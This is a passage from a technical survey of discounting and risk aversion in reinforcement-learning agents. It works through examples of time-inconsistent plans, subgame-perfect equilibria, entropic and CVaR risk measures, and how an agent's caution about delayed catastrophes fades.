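The bound grows in proportion to the range of the rewards. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 times the largest ordinary gain, a bound of 0.004 becomes about 43. A rounding error that is harmless for ordinary rewards may therefore matter for catastrophes, so a designer would have to check the bound against the largest loss.

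### Three agents facing the same choice

An agent with inconsistent weights can respond in three ways. A precommitted agent binds itself to the plan that looks best at the start. A naive agent replans at every step without expecting to change its mind. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and chooses the best plan that it will actually follow.

Adding an earlier decision to the example shows how they differ. At step 0, the agent can start a project that brings an immediate gain of 0.2. The project creates the expected loss of 5 at step 18 unless the agent takes the precaution at step 9, which reduces its reward by 1.

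| Agent | Starts the project | Pays for the precaution | Value by the weights of step 0 | Expected total without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Yes | Yes | 0.10 | −0.8 |
| Naive | Yes | No | −0.06 | −4.8 |
| Sophisticated | No | Not needed | 0 | 0 |

The naive agent starts the project only because it expects to take the precaution. The sophisticated agent correctly predicts that it won't take the precaution at step 9, so it compares the gain of 0.20 with the full loss of 0.26 and declines.

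Foresight helps here only because the agent can refuse the project. If the gain were 0.3, the sophisticated agent would start the project and leave out the precaution, as the naive agent does. If the danger already existed at step 0, both agents would again leave out the precaution. But the sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.16 at step 0 for a device that forced it to take the precaution later. The naive agent would see no use for such a device, but an advanced AI system that could foresee its own reversals might build one.

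The precommitted agent gets the highest return under the step 0 discount weights, but it still accepts a project with an average undiscounted return of -0.8, because committing to the first plan also preserves any faults in the weights used to choose it.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, give another reason to prefer the sophisticated plan. The precommitted plan is optimal only from the initial time and state, and over a long run events may differ from what the agent expected. This objection is strongest when the agent's model is wrong, because a precommitted plan can still specify different actions for any events the agent foresaw.

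Naive replanning can also go wrong at every step. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the rewards at the current step and the next one, without discounting either. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. Because the next step always offers slightly more, the agent keeps waiting and never collects anything. An agent with exponential discounting stops waiting and collects after a finite number of steps, because discounting eventually outweighs the improvement. Game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth have the same kind of limited horizon, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes them serious trouble because most strategic games don't have this reward structure.

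### Equilibria among successive selves

The ordinary Bellman equation cannot give the sophisticated agent's plan because it uses a single factor, γ, to convert all values at the next step into values now, and no single factor does this under hyperbolic discounting. Viewed from step 0 instead of step 9, the penalty for taking the precaution shrinks to a tenth of its size (from 1 to 0.10), while the loss shrinks only to about half (from 0.50 to 0.26).

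The usual solution treats the agent at each step as a separate player, often called a self. Each player chooses one action and values future rewards using the discount weights for its own step. A policy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if no player, in any situation, would gain by changing its action while later players follow the policy.

When the problem has a last step, backward induction finds such a policy. In the project example, the last decision is whether to pay at step 9, and the player at that step does not. The player at step 0 takes this as given and declines the project. With more steps, the same method fixes the last player's action first, then the action of the player before it, and so on back to the first.

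Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium also exists when the problem never ends, as long as rewards in the distant future contribute almost nothing to the total. With hyperbolic weights, this condition excludes a steady reward that continues forever. For the proof, they end the problem at later and later times, solve each version by backward induction, and show that some sequence of the solutions converges to an equilibrium of the full problem.

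There may be several equilibria, and some may be better than others. The agent that waited forever has exactly two. In one, the players at odd-numbered steps collect, so the first player takes 1/2. In the other, the players at even-numbered steps collect, so the first player waits and the second takes 2/3. Both are better than never collecting, but the definition of equilibrium does not select the better one. The same problem arises in economics. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* recounts that Krusell and Smith found a continuum of equilibria when they put quasi-hyperbolic discounting into a standard growth model. Lattimore and Hutter regard this problem as a reason to use consistent weights from the start.

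A designer cannot always get the same behaviour more simply by choosing a different discount function. Lattimore and Hutter construct an equilibrium policy that is not optimal under any single set of weights. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues give a simple case in which the first player discounts with γ = 0.1 and all later players with γ = 0.8. In the starting state, the equilibrium action differs from what an agent would choose if it used either discount factor throughout.

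Gan and colleagues also show how to construct an equilibrium when each player discounts exponentially but the discount factor changes with age. If the factor converges to a limit, all players after a certain step agree on a policy, except at some exceptional limits. Standard methods can find that policy, and backward induction then works out the policy for earlier steps. But they prove that, in general, deciding whether a given first action belongs to any equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, meaning the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. With a constant discount factor, an optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time.

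For problems with a known last step, Lesmana and Pun propose backward policy iteration. The algorithm starts with any policy and sweeps from the last step to the first. At each step it picks the best action given the updated actions of the later players, and it repeats the sweep until the policy stops changing. Because the players cannot all share one value estimate, the algorithm also tracks how earlier players value each later reward, which takes more memory and computation.

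Model-free learning methods are more recent. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) alternate between solving an ordinary, time-consistent problem with certain auxiliary functions held fixed and updating those functions. They test the method on two investment problems, one with non-exponential discounting. Lesmana and Pun also use an investment problem, and none of these tests involves a rare catastrophe. Even a perfect method would find only a policy that the agent's successive selves agree to follow, which in the precaution example is to do nothing.

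### Does an unknown hazard rate justify hyperbolic discounting?

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) gives the main defence of hyperbolic weights. If the hazard rate λ is constant and known, discounting is exponential, because the weight at time t is the chance of surviving until then, e^(−λt). Sozou supposes instead that the rate is constant but unknown.

The agent must then average the survival chance over all the rates it considers possible. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, set out the case in which its beliefs follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k), and the average is

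∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. If the true rate is high, the reward will probably disappear early. A reward that has lasted a long time is therefore probably in a safe environment, where waiting one more step adds little risk of losing it.

This reasoning also requires the agent to learn from its own survival. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive the updated beliefs, which in Sozou's case lower the expected hazard rate from k to k/(1 + ks) after s steps. With k = 1, an agent that reaches step 9 expects a rate of 0.1. It gives the loss nine steps later a weight of 1/(1 + 0.1 × 9) = 0.53, so the loss counts for 2.6 against a cost of 1. This is the same ratio as at step 0, so the agent takes the precaution as planned.

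In the terms of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, the weights at step 9 are ten times the weights for the same dates at step 0. Halevy (2005) proves a general version in *Diminishing Impatience*. Whatever pattern the risk follows, an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule keeps its plans if and only if its pure time preference, the part of discounting that does not reflect risk, is exponential. An agent can therefore discount hyperbolically when asked about several delays on one day, and still carry out everything it planned.

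The agent that abandoned the precaution applied the weights 1/(1 + kt) afresh at every step, as though surviving had taught it nothing about the hazard rate. Starting afresh would be right if the environment drew a new hazard rate at step 9. The agent should then return to its original beliefs, and the loss would count for only 0.5 at that step. But an agent that accounted for the new draw at step 0 would give the loss a weight of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The loss would then count for 0.05 and the cost of the precaution for 0.10, so the agent would never plan the precaution. A reversal occurs only if the agent's forecast at step 0 contradicts its beliefs at step 9.

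In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin similarly conclude that Sozou's model explains why people may be more patient about two distant rewards than about two near ones, but not why they reverse a single choice as it draws closer. They also argue that survival should make the agent more determined to keep to a patient plan. The calculation above gives a weaker result, since the ratio stays at 2.6. The agent would become more patient only if it had other evidence of safety, such as seeing several independent promises survive.

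Their own explanation is that the timing of an outcome is uncertain. Suppose a small loss is likely soon and a larger one later, but either could come early. At first the agent prefers the small loss, partly because the large one might come at any moment. As time passes and neither loss occurs, an early loss becomes less likely, and the agent may switch to the larger, later one. The agent is responding to new information, though an observer would see an abandoned precaution. If it switches in the same way when the dates are fixed, however, it will make the hyperbolic agent's mistake.

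Sozou's defence has a further limit when applied to catastrophes. It weights a future loss by the chance that the process lasts long enough for the loss to occur, which is reasonable if the end of the process also removes the danger. But if an operator may shut down a robot at any time and the chemical it has spilled will still reach a river, the damage should not be weighted by the chance that the robot is still running.

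### Discounting gains and catastrophes at different rates

A designer might discount ordinary rewards quickly to keep training stable and discount catastrophes slowly to protect against disasters. The combined objective is generally time-inconsistent, even though each part is discounted exponentially.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses between work and play at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5, discounted at γ = 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3, discounted at γ = 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, more than any other plan, so the agent plays now and plans to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same rewards and discount factors, so it plays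 again, and it ends up playing forever.

The same thing happens when an action brings a gain but risks a catastrophe. Suppose each risky action brings a gain of 0.5 and, twenty steps later, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2,500, which is an expected loss of 2.5. The agent discounts gains by a factor of 0.5 per step and catastrophes by a factor of 0.9. At the time of the action, the expected loss counts for 2.5 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.30.

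| Plan | Value of gains | Value of expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it once, then stop | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
| Take it twice, then stop | 0.75 | −0.58 | 0.17 |
| Take it at every step | 1.00 | −3.04 | −2.04 |

The agent plans to take the risk once. If it replans with the same weights at every step, it takes the risk every time, which is the worst of the four plans. Discounting catastrophes more slowly gives future losses a large weight in the plan, but it has little effect on the comparison the agent makes when it acts.

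Pitis proves that no clever choice of rewards and discounts for the combined objective can remove the problem in general. The theorem imposes four requirements:

- The agent maximises expected utility.
- It keeps its plans.
- It is indifferent between two options whenever each separate objective is indifferent between them.
- The method works for any pair of valid objectives, and each objective has some influence.

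No combined objective that depends only on the current state and action meets all four when the discount rates may differ.

The reason is that when two policies have the same value under the first objective but different values under the second, any difference between them in the combined objective must come from the second. The combined discount therefore has to match the second objective's discount. By the same argument with the objectives swapped, it must also match the first's, which is possible only if the two discounts are equal.

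A designer can avoid the impossibility by using one discount factor for both terms, but must then raise the penalty for catastrophes to offset the discounting over a delay that may be unknown.

### Adding memory to the state

Pitis's other solution gives the agent memory by adding one number per objective to the state to record that objective's current weight. At every step, the agent multiplies this number by γᵢ/γ_Σ, where γᵢ is the objective's discount factor and γ_Σ is the discount factor for the combined value. The theorem does not specify γ_Σ, but γ_Σ cancels in the ratio of the two weights.

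If γ_Σ = 0.9 in the example, the catastrophe weight stays at 1 and the gain weight is multiplied by 5/9 at each step. At the second step, a gain of 0.5 counts for 0.28, which is less than the expected loss of 0.30, so the agent stops after taking one risk, as it planned.

The gain weight keeps falling, to 0.003 after ten steps. The agent would then need a gain of about 109 to accept the risk it first took for a gain of 0.5. This may suit a designer who wants an agent to grow more careful, but the agent's later choices all depend on its preferences at the first step. Pitis raises this objection and suggests two compromises, one of which is to reset the weights every N steps. This agent would then take one risk every N steps for as long as it runs.

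The other, which Pitis calls historical discounting, moves the weights partway back towards their starting values at each step. If the agent keeps 90 per cent of the updated weight and adds 10 per cent of the original, the gain weight settles at 0.2. The agent still takes the first risk, but in the long run it needs a gain of about 1.5 to take another. The designer can set this long-run ratio, but doing so introduces a small inconsistency.

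An agent with a single hyperbolic objective needs to remember only the current time step to stay consistent. It keeps the weights it gave to each calendar date at step 0 and divides them by the weight of the current date. The agent that learns from its survival has the same weights, and they lead it to take the precaution. Schultheis and colleagues build these weights into a value function that depends on both time and state, and Moghimi and colleagues use the same idea in a learning agent. Knowing the time step does not by itself make the objective consistent, so Moghimi and colleagues' simulations compare their agent with one that knows the time step but restarts its weights at every step.

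An agent that uses a clock to discount from the start of its run keeps its plans, but its willingness to take delayed risks depends on its age. In the earlier example, the agent is offered a gain of 1 now with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss 100 steps later. With k = 1, the agent at step 0 accepts unless the loss exceeds 101,000. At step 99, its effective hyperbolic rate has fallen to 0.01, and it refuses if the loss exceeds 2,000. The agent foresaw this change, so it does not abandon its plans, but it takes its largest delayed risks at the start of the run. If the designer restarts the clock with every new task, the agent becomes willing to take those risks again.

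## Discounting combined with explicit risk aversion

A designer who doubts that discounting alone will keep an agent away from rare disasters can also make the agent explicitly risk-averse. How discounting and risk aversion interact depends on whether the aversion applies to each reward separately or to the discounted total.

### Utility of each reward or of the total

In the first design, the agent passes every reward through a concave utility function u and maximises the expected discounted sum of the results. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) gives an example of a preference that this design cannot express. Plan A costs $1,000 today for certain. Plan B has a 4.75 per cent chance of costing $1,000 a day for 20 days, starting today, and otherwise costs nothing. B costs $950 on average but can cost $20,000, so a risk-averse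 person may well prefer A.

No choice of u produces that preference. Let v be the harm that u assigns to a payment of $1,000. Plan A causes a harm of v. Plan B causes an expected harm of 0.0475v on each of 20 days, which adds up to 0.95v without discounting and less with it. The agent chooses B however steeply u penalises large losses, because no single payment exceeds $1,000. u also adds no extra penalty for a disaster that builds up from many small losses with a common cause, such as a slow leak.

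An agent that applies the entropic risk measure to the total can prefer A. With β = 0.00001 per dollar and no discounting, it values B the same as a guaranteed payment of $1,046.

An advantage of applying utility to each reward is that an agent that refuses a gamble today also plans to refuse it at any later date. This is because a gamble X at step t is worth d(t)E[u(X)], which has the same sign at every t. Under exponential discounting, the agent's plans also stay consistent, since u only changes the rewards. An agent that applies utility to the discounted total loses both properties.

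### Why caution fades with delay

Suppose an entropic agent with risk aversion β considers a gamble X that it will face at step t. Discounting shrinks every outcome to d(t)X, so the agent values the gamble at

−(1/β) log E[e^(−β·d(t)·X)] = d(t) × { −(1/(β·d(t))) log E[e^(−(β·d(t))·X)] }.

The expression in braces is the entropic value of the original gamble for an agent with risk aversion β·d(t). Delay therefore lowers the agent's effective risk aversion as well as the size of the stakes.

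Both functions discount the first step by about five per cent, but at t = 50 the discount weight is about 0.08 for γ = 0.95 and about 0.29 for k = 0.05. The table applies these functions to the gamble from the first section, which has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 50. The agent starts with β = 0.1. The table shows the values inside the braces, before the final multiplication by d(t).

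| Step of the gamble | Effective β, γ = 0.95 | Value | Effective β, k = 0.05 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | −8.7 | 0.100 | −8.7 |
| 10 | 0.060 | −2.1 | 0.067 | −2.8 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 0.38 | 0.029 | −0.13 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 0.017 | 0.20 |

A risk-neutral agent values the gamble at 0.49. The exponential agent plans to refuse it up to step 27 and accept it from step 28. The hyperbolic agent plans to refuse it up to step 62.

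Discounting thus shrinks both a late catastrophic loss and the extra penalty for its severity. Suppose an action brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100. With β = 0.1, the agent requires an immediate gain of 31.4 to accept the action if the loss would also be immediate, which is 314 times the expected loss. If the loss would arrive 100 steps later and γ = 0.99, it requires 0.37, about ten times the discounted expected loss. At 1,000 steps, it requires almost exactly the discounted expected loss, as a risk-neutral agent would. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.01 still requires 1.6 times its discounted expected loss at that delay.

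A catastrophe can be large enough to keep its extra weight. What matters is the product β·L·d(D): the exponential utility magnifies the loss strongly if the product is well above 1 and hardly at all if it is well below 1. An agent offered a gain g now with a probability p of a loss L after D steps accepts if

e^(βg) − 1 > p(e^(β·L·d(D)) − 1).

For a gain of 1, a probability of one in a thousand and β = 0.1, the smallest loss that deters the agent is about 47/d(D). For a risk-neutral agent it is 1,000/d(D), so risk aversion divides the limit by about 21 at every delay. But at γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, the risk-averse agent still accepts a possible loss of up to 1.1 million. Raising β lowers this limit, but never below g/d(D), or about 23,000 here, because even an agent that considers only the worst case accepts any smaller loss. Risk aversion therefore lets a designer deter the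 agent with a smaller penalty, but that penalty must still grow in proportion to 1/d(D).

### How a cautious plan becomes risk-neutral

If an agent commits to its first plan, its behaviour shows its risk aversion fading over time. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, study an agent that enters a lottery at every second step. The prize is always 7 and arrives one step later. The agent can pay 1 for an 80 per cent chance of winning, play free with a 50 per cent chance, or receive 1 and play with a 20 per cent chance.

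With γ = 0.95 and β = 1, the best plan takes the payment of 1 in the first four rounds and the 80 per cent chance in every round after that. This plan is worth 22.8, compared with 21.4 for the best plan that makes the same choice in every round. The lottery does not change between rounds, but the agent switches in the fifth because its effective risk aversion has fallen to 0.66, just below the level at which it is indifferent between the two options. With γ = 0.99, it would take the payment of 1 for the first 20 rounds.

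Bäuerle and colleagues generalize this pattern by proving that, in any problem with finitely many states and actions, some optimal plan settles into a fixed rule after a finite number of steps. The effective risk aversion βγ^t eventually gets close enough to zero that one rule is always optimal, and that rule is also optimal for a risk-neutral agent. From then on, risk aversion matters only for breaking ties. Among rules with the same expected return, the agent picks one with the smallest variance. The result goes back to work by Jaquette in the 1970s, but Bäuerle and colleagues found an error in the earlier argument and gave a new proof.

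Moghimi and colleagues prove a similar result for other smooth, strictly increasing utility functions and for general discount functions whose weights have a finite sum. If rewards are bounded, the agent's ranking of actions approaches the risk-neutral one as time passes. This happens because discounting confines later rewards to ever shorter sections of the utility curve, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough section.

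They also bound the cost of giving up risk aversion at a chosen step T. For an entropic agent, switching to the risk-neutral policy at that step lowers the value of the plan, measured at step 0, by at most

β·Δ²·W²/8,

where Δ is the gap between the largest and smallest possible reward and W is the sum of all discount weights from step T onwards. With β = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, switching at step 50 costs at most 0.03. If a catastrophe widens the range of rewards to 1,000, the bound becomes about 30,000, which is no use to anyone. The agent would have to stay risk-averse until step 151 to bring it below 1. Even then the switch seems cheap mainly because a loss of 1,000 at step 151 counts for only 0.43 at step 0. The bound measures harm to the discounted objective, so it cannot show that the switch is safe for whoever suffers the loss.

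Hyperbolic weights have no finite sum, so Moghimi and colleagues replace them after step T with exponential weights that keep the discount ratio reached at that step. With k = 0.05, β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for a switch at step 50 is 5.1, about 170 times the exponential agent's. Risk aversion can therefore influence a hyperbolic agent's choices for much longer.

### Hyperbolic discounting can attract or repel

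The grid of six targets in the first section shows that changing the discount function can push agents with different risk attitudes in opposite directions. Every uncertain target has two equally likely payoffs. The table lists the best choice in each of the six cases Moghimi and colleagues compute.

| Risk aversion | Exponential, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 or 0 at step 3 | 40 or 0 at step 1 |
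| β = 0.5 | 40 or 10 at step 5 | 70 or 20 at step 9 |
| β = 1.5 | 20 for certain at step 7 | 40 or 30 at step 11 |

Hyperbolic discounting leads the risk-neutral agent to choose an earlier gamble and both risk-averse agents to choose a later, safer payoff. The risk-averse agents place little value on the two nearest targets, which may give no reward. An entropic agent values a 50% chance of a large prize, with nothing otherwise, at most at about (log 2)/β, which is 1.39 at β = 0.5, so it values the gambles for prizes of 40 and 70 almost equally.

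Among the remaining targets, hyperbolic discounting penalises extra delay less. The agent with β = 1.5 values the certain 20 at 4.19 under exponential discounting but at 2.50 under hyperbolic discounting. The value of the last target falls only from 2.88 to 2.79, so it becomes the best choice.

The grid contains no losses, and its payoffs suit the demonstration, but it still rules out any general claim that hyperbolic discounting makes agents bolder or more careful. Moghimi and colleagues also run experiments on wealth management and Atari games, but the values in the grid are exact.

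### A reversal under exponential discounting

Exponential discounting keeps a risk-neutral agent's plans stable, but not those of an agent that applies exponential utility to the discounted total. In Osogami's example, there are two possible payments. Payment X is $1,000, due in one year with probability 0.3, and payment Y is $2,000, due in two years with probability 0.1. The discount factor is 0.92 per year and β is 0.001 per dollar. The agent learns nothing about either payment during the first year.

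| Equivalent certain cost | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $373.5 | $367.0 | Y |
| Just before the end of year 1 | $415.7 | $425.0 | X |

Today the agent prefers Y, and a year later it prefers X, though only time has passed. Both payments have grown in present value, and the risk premium has grown more for Y, the rarer and larger payment. A risk-neutral agent prefers Y on both dates. Switching to X raises the risk-averse agent's expected cost, measured at the later date, from $184 to $300.

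This reversal makes the agent more cautious, whereas the hyperbolic agent's reversal leads it to abandon its precautions. An entropic agent that replans at every step uses its full β each time, so it refuses gambles it had planned to accept. That may be desirable when the gamble is dangerous. But replanning comes too late if the agent has already taken an irreversible action with delayed consequences, because it was less cautious about late losses when it chose that action.

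The agent would keep its plan if it lowered its risk aversion to βγ = 0.00092 after a year. It would then value X at $406 and Y at $399 and stay with Y. So with γ below 1, an entropic agent cannot in general have all three of these properties: a discounted total as its objective, constant risk aversion, and stable plans.

### Committing to the first plan with a stock

One option is to keep the discounted total and the stable plan, and accept that the agent becomes less cautious over time. The agent then needs some memory, because its best action may depend on what it has already earned. The standard method in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* adds the reward so far, or stock, and the current discount weight to the state. An entropic agent needs only the weight, because past reward multiplies the exponential utility of every option by the same factor. Most other utilities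 also require the stock.

Moghimi and colleagues extend the stock to any discount function. They divide the discounted reward collected so far by the current weight d(t) to express it in units of the current step. If k = 1 and the agent receives 6 at step 0 and 6 at step 1, these rewards are worth 6 + 3 = 9 at step 0. At step 2, where d(2) = 1/3, the stock is 9 / (1/3) = 27, so a loss of 27 at that step would cancel both rewards.

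In general, the total return discounted to step 0 equals d(t) times the sum of the stock and the discounted future return. An agent that knows the time, the state and the stock can therefore judge every later action by its original objective. If the problem has a known last step, Moghimi and colleagues prove that backward induction over these three variables finds an optimal plan. This approach requires a larger state, a policy that changes with time and a commitment to whatever the designer chose at step 0.

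CVaR is an obvious alternative, because multiplying a gamble by d(t) multiplies its CVaR by d(t). The gamble in the earlier table has a CVaR of −9.2 over the worst five per cent of cases. Discounting shrinks this to −0.7 at step 50 with γ = 0.95 but never makes it positive, so an agent that judges the gamble on its own refuses it at any delay.

Within a longer run, however, the agent can stop caring. Its CVaR in the worst fraction q of cases equals the largest value, over all thresholds b, of

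b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/q,

where G is the total return. Once the agent has fixed b, only a shortfall below b counts. Suppose it has reached step 50 with a discounted total of 5 above the threshold. A loss of 50 now counts for 3.8 and cannot bring the total below b. If nothing else can either, the agent is indifferent between avoiding that loss and causing it. Moghimi and colleagues note that CVaR can have this effect once the stock is large enough.

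Adding a share of the ordinary mean to the objective breaks the tie between outcomes above the threshold, but the agent is then risk-neutral there. An agent too far below the threshold to recover is also risk-neutral, because each further unit of loss counts the same. CVaR therefore avoids the loss of caution caused by shrinking stakes, but a precommitted agent's caution still depends on how well the run has gone.

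### Applying the risk measure at every step

A designer can instead keep risk aversion constant by applying it to the value of the next state at every step:

V(s) = max over actions of [r + γ·ρ(V(next state))],

where ρ is a risk measure such as the entropic one. Such objectives are called recursive, nested or dynamic, while one that applies ρ once to the total is static. The recursive objective has a Bellman equation, and for the entropic measure a fixed rule is optimal.

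*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* gives an example in which the static and recursive agents behave differently. Every second step, the agent chooses between a 50% chance of receiving 8 one step later and a certain 1 now plus a 10% chance of receiving 8 one step later. With γ = 0.5, a risk-neutral agent always takes the 50% chance. With β = 1, the static agent takes the certain 1 at the first choice and the 50% chance at every later choice, while the recursive agent always takes the certain 1.

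*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines time consistency for risk measures. If two cost streams are equal now, and the first looks no riskier than the second from the next step onwards, the first must also look no riskier today. Under some standard conditions, only measures with a step-by-step form meet this requirement.

The step-by-step form generally changes the objective. Osogami describes a journey that takes 10 minutes in normal traffic, which has probability 0.9. In heavy traffic it takes between 20 and 80 minutes, with all times equally likely. The average over the worst half of all cases is 18 minutes. Averaging over the worst half within each traffic condition, and then over the worst half of those results, gives 21 minutes. Adding a moment at which the traveller learns the traffic condition makes the same journey look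 worse.

*Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026) reports that, among a broad class of risk measures that depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, only the entropic family is time-consistent. For other measures, the recursive value depends on how often the agent makes decisions. Doubling a robot's decision rate may therefore unintentionally change how cautious it is.

Caution can also compound when a risk measure is applied at every step. Suppose a disaster requires two independent failures in successive steps, each with a probability of one per cent, so its true probability is 0.01 per cent. CVaR at the five per cent level gives the disaster a weight of 0.2 per cent if applied once to the total, but 4 per cent if applied at both steps. The larger penalty might suit a nuclear plant, but it could prevent a delivery robot from making any deliveries.

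The choice between a static and a recursive objective therefore depends partly on what the designer wants. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* argues that a static objective may let an agent enter dangerous states as long as the risk of the whole run stays acceptable, while a recursive one discourages entering them at each step and may be too conservative. For CVaR, the difference can be smaller than it seems. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a result by Godin that, under technical conditions, the plan with the best static CVaR is consistent with a CVaR whose level varies over time. The right sequence of levels is hard to derive, so the paper instead compares a precommitted agent with a step-by-step agent at a fixed level.

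A recursive agent's caution about a late loss also depends on when it learns whether the loss will happen. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1, the one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100 after 100 steps carries a penalty of 11.5 if chance decides the outcome at the last step, because the agent applies risk aversion to the full loss and then discounts the result. The penalty is only 0.38 if chance decides the outcome one step after the action, because the agent then applies risk aversion to a loss that discounting has already shrunk. Recursive risk aversion therefore gives much less protection against a disaster that becomes certain long before it does damage, such as a chemical leak that takes months to reach a river.

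### The amount of data that recursive caution requires

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* also proves that a patient, risk-averse agent can need an enormous amount of data. Even with a simulator that can sample any action in any state, the worst-case number of samples grows at least in proportion to e^(β/(1−γ)) if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 7 at γ = 0.95, 22,000 at γ = 0.99 and 10^43 at γ = 0.999. For a risk-neutral agent, the number of samples grows only as a power of the horizon.

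The algorithm in that paper needs a number of samples proportional to the square of this exponential factor. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) report in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* that later work has reduced the exponent to match the lower bound. They prove that the exponential factor remains when the agent learns from a fixed dataset. The number of samples needed then also depends on how well the data cover the states that the best policy would visit.

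These are worst-case results, and many problems will be easier, but they count against handling late catastrophes by raising both γ, so that the agent gives them more weight, and β, so that it is more averse to them. A designer who makes the horizon ten times as long must make β a tenth as large to keep the exponent constant. Large losses can also increase the exponent, because multiplying all rewards by 1,000 has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by 1,000. If gains are 1 and a loss can be 1,000, the exponent can therefore be up to 1,000 times as large for the same β.

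### Removing the discount

Without discounting, the entropic agent's static and recursive objectives coincide, its risk aversion stays constant, and its plans remain stable. Late losses also count in full. Removing discounting may be the simplest solution for a task with a known last step, though the agent ignores any damage that occurs after the task ends.

Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, argue that agents that never stop learning need a different foundation for measuring risk. They argue that a static measure with a finite horizon ignores everything after that horizon, while one with an infinite horizon would require unlimited memory. They also reject nested measures because they think time consistency prevents new observations from changing how the agent ranks risks. This objection to nested measures seems too strong. Time consistency only requires the agent to prefer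 one option to another today if it will have that preference whatever it observes next. The agent may still rank the two options differently after different observations.

Rojas and Lee propose measures of long-run risk instead, with the average reward per step as their case study. For the entropic measure, the corresponding criterion is the limit, as the number of steps n grows, of

−(1/(βn)) log E[e^(−β(r₀ + r₁ + … + r₍ₙ₋₁₎))].

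A fixed rule can be optimal under this criterion, and Bäuerle and colleagues describe how to find it. If γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounted plan uses at its first step is optimal for the long-run average. An agent that replans at every step with its full β always uses this rule. Naive replanning can therefore be optimal in the long run, even though it looks like a mistake under the discounted objective. The discounted plan itself may eventually settle into a different rule, as it does in the lottery when β is 1.

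This result assumes that the process keeps mixing, so that its starting state matters less and less. An absorbing catastrophe violates that assumption. Suppose the agent earns r per step while it survives and 0 after ruin. If an action brings a one-off probability p of ruin, the expectation in the formula approaches p as n grows, and the criterion approaches −(log p)/(βn), which tends to 0. The agent scores the action as if ruin were certain, however small p is. If some policy carries no risk of ruin and earns more than zero per step, the agent will choose it, however much reward it gives up. But if every policy carries some risk of ruin, they all score 0, and the criterion no longer distinguishes a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin from a 50% chance.

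## Weighting past rewards

The stock described in the previous section gives old rewards more weight than new ones. A designer can also make rewards lose weight as they age. The effect on risk-taking depends on whether past rewards are part of the score the agent maximises or evidence about what an action yields.

### A score that forgets

In Dohmen and Trivedi's past-discounted payoff, each reward is multiplied by a factor γ at every step after it arrives. This payoff often doesn't converge. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 2 and γ = 0.5, it ends up alternating between about 2.67 and 3.33. Dohmen and Trivedi therefore judge an endless run by the payoff's lower limit, the lowest level to which it keeps returning.

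Suppose the agent gains 1 at every step except each hundredth, when it loses 50. Its average reward is 0.49 per step, and its score is lowest just after a loss. Once the pattern has run for a long time, the low point S satisfies

S = −50 + γ(1 − γ⁹⁹)/(1 − γ) + γ¹⁰⁰S.

| γ | Low point, just after a loss | High point, just before a loss | Steady reward per step with the same low point |
|---|---|---|---|
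| 0.9 | −41.0 | 10.0 | −4.10 |
| 0.99 | 19.6 | 70.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 464 | 515 | 0.46 |

An agent that maximises the lower limit with γ = 0.9 would rather lose 4 at every step than accept this pattern, although the pattern is profitable on average. At the same γ, the high point is almost what the score would be if the losses never happened. With this short memory, evaluating the agent just after each disaster makes it extremely cautious, while evaluating it just before makes it indifferent to the disasters. With a longer memory, the last column approaches the true average of 0.49.

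The order of rewards matters too. With γ = 0.1, the repeating sequence 2, 1, 200, 100 has a low point of 2.4. When Dohmen and Trivedi rearrange the same rewards as 200, 2, 100, 1, the low point rises to 11.2 because a large reward now comes just before each small one. An agent with this objective can therefore improve its score by placing a gain just before a loss, without reducing the loss.

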